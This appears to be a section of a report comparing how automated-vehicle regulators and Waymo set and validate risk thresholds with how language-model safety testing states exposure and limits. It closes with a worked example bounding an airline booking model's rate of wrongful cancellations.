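The JRC also notes that the suggested limit of 10^−7 reflects the record of all drivers, whereas the EU rules ask manufacturers to consider how competent and careful people drive, where such data exist. Under a principle called positive risk balance, an automated vehicle must cause fewer injuries and deaths than human drivers, but sources differ on the human benchmark. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* uses a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. An industry white paper discussed in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the average human driver, which is an easier standard to meet because the average includes drunk and tired drivers.

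ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise without a component failure, permits several such principles. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a manufacturer can derive its limit from accident statistics, the limits of comparable systems, or an assessment of whether further risk reduction is feasible. Whether a vehicle passes can depend on which principle the manufacturer chooses.

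*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves new versions of its driving software. The company uses twelve criteria, including predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, performance in scenarios with a high potential for injury, and compliance with traffic rules. It sets targets for each criterion before the evaluation, but the paper does not include them. Favarò and colleagues write that adding up all the risks in one number is "not currently achievable", so senior staff weigh the criteria together.

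Waymo also controls exposure. When it approves a release, its Safety Board sets the maximum mileage for the fleet, divides that mileage among cities and introduces the software in stages. A mileage cap can keep the expected number of crashes small even if the bound on the crash rate is loose.

The newest international rules rely on similar arguments. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits and monitor performance on the road (UN News, 2026). The regulation on vehicle approval is not yet final. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and a six-month period for objections follows (United Nations, 2026).

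Tests of language models often state neither exposure nor a threshold. Jones and colleagues describe the standard procedure in early 2025 as running hundreds or thousands of queries and flagging a risk if any output shows the unwanted behaviour. If 1,000 queries produce no such output, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, which would allow three million severe outputs a day at a billion queries a day. The true number is probably far lower, because developers choose test queries that are likely to cause failures, but the test does not show how much lower.

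### Should the threshold be a number?

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that even approximate quantitative analysis often leads to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis. With a numerical limit, engineers can also calculate how much they have to improve a system. If the limit for the whole vehicle is 10^−7 deaths per hour and one hazard may account for a tenth of it, a system with a rate of 10^−6 for that hazard must reduce the rate a hundredfold. Publishing the number in advance also allows the kind of outside check that Kaur recommends.

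Critics can reply that using numbers gives more weight to harms that are easy to count. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds it unclear how the European and United Nations rules it examined would address anything beyond net accident statistics. For example, a vehicle could reduce total deaths but kill more cyclists, and an overall limit would not reveal this. The JRC warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommends combining the figures with qualitative arguments. A precise limit can also give false confidence if nobody can test it, as with a limit of 10^−7 deaths per hour before a vehicle has driven millions of hours.

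These objections are good reasons not to rely on a single total, but they do not justify having no numbers. Separate limits for cyclists and passengers would expose the problem in the example, and qualitative criteria can cover harms that nobody can yet count. Waymo's process combines numerical and qualitative criteria, and a single event can still block a release. However, its targets are unpublished, so outsiders cannot compare the results with them.

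Even if everyone agrees to use a threshold, someone still has to set it. The white paper discussed in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* defines acceptable risk partly as risk that the developing company accepts, which gives developers "an outsized vote". Under the EU rules, the manufacturer proposes the criteria, but a public authority must be satisfied before the vehicle enters service, so the party that profits from the risk is at least not the one that approves it. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety afterwards.

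### A worked claim

Suppose an airline wants a language model to handle emailed booking requests without human approval. The airline worries most that the model will cancel a booking the customer wanted to keep. It tests the model on a copy of its booking system, where mistakes don't affect real bookings.

A classifier checks every run, and two employees reread each run that it flags. Out of 100 known wrongful cancellations, the classifier caught 90, so its sensitivity is at least 82%. In 300,000 test runs, the employees confirm no wrongful cancellation. The airline divides its 5% error probability equally between the sensitivity and the count, which makes the zero-failure bound 3.7/n instead of 3/n. The upper bound on the rate is therefore

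3.7 / (0.82 × 300,000) = 1.5 in 100,000

| Item | The airline's claim | Does a best-of-K score supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A random sample of last year's emails, excluding senders who search for failures | No, but the benchmark's description names its test cases |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no cut-off, one run per email; customers cannot change these | No, but a careful report gives them with the score |
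| Severity | Cancelling a booking that the customer wanted to keep, at an average loss of 600 euros | No |
| Judge | Classifier with a sensitivity of at least 82%, then two readers | No |
| Sample count | 300,000 runs, with no confirmed severe output | Only the number of outputs, from K and the number of cases |
| Bound | At most 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence | No |
| Exposure | 2,000 emails a day, so at most 11 expected wrongful cancellations a year | No |
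| Threshold | At most 12 expected a year, a limit that a consumer authority set before the test | No |

The claim depends on the assumptions that next year's emails resemble last year's, that new failures resemble the 100 known ones and that the two readers never dismiss a real failure. It also applies only up to about 2,200 emails a day. If the airline receives more, the expected number of wrongful cancellations could exceed 12 a year, and the airline would have to run a larger test, send some emails to its staff or ask the authority for a different threshold.
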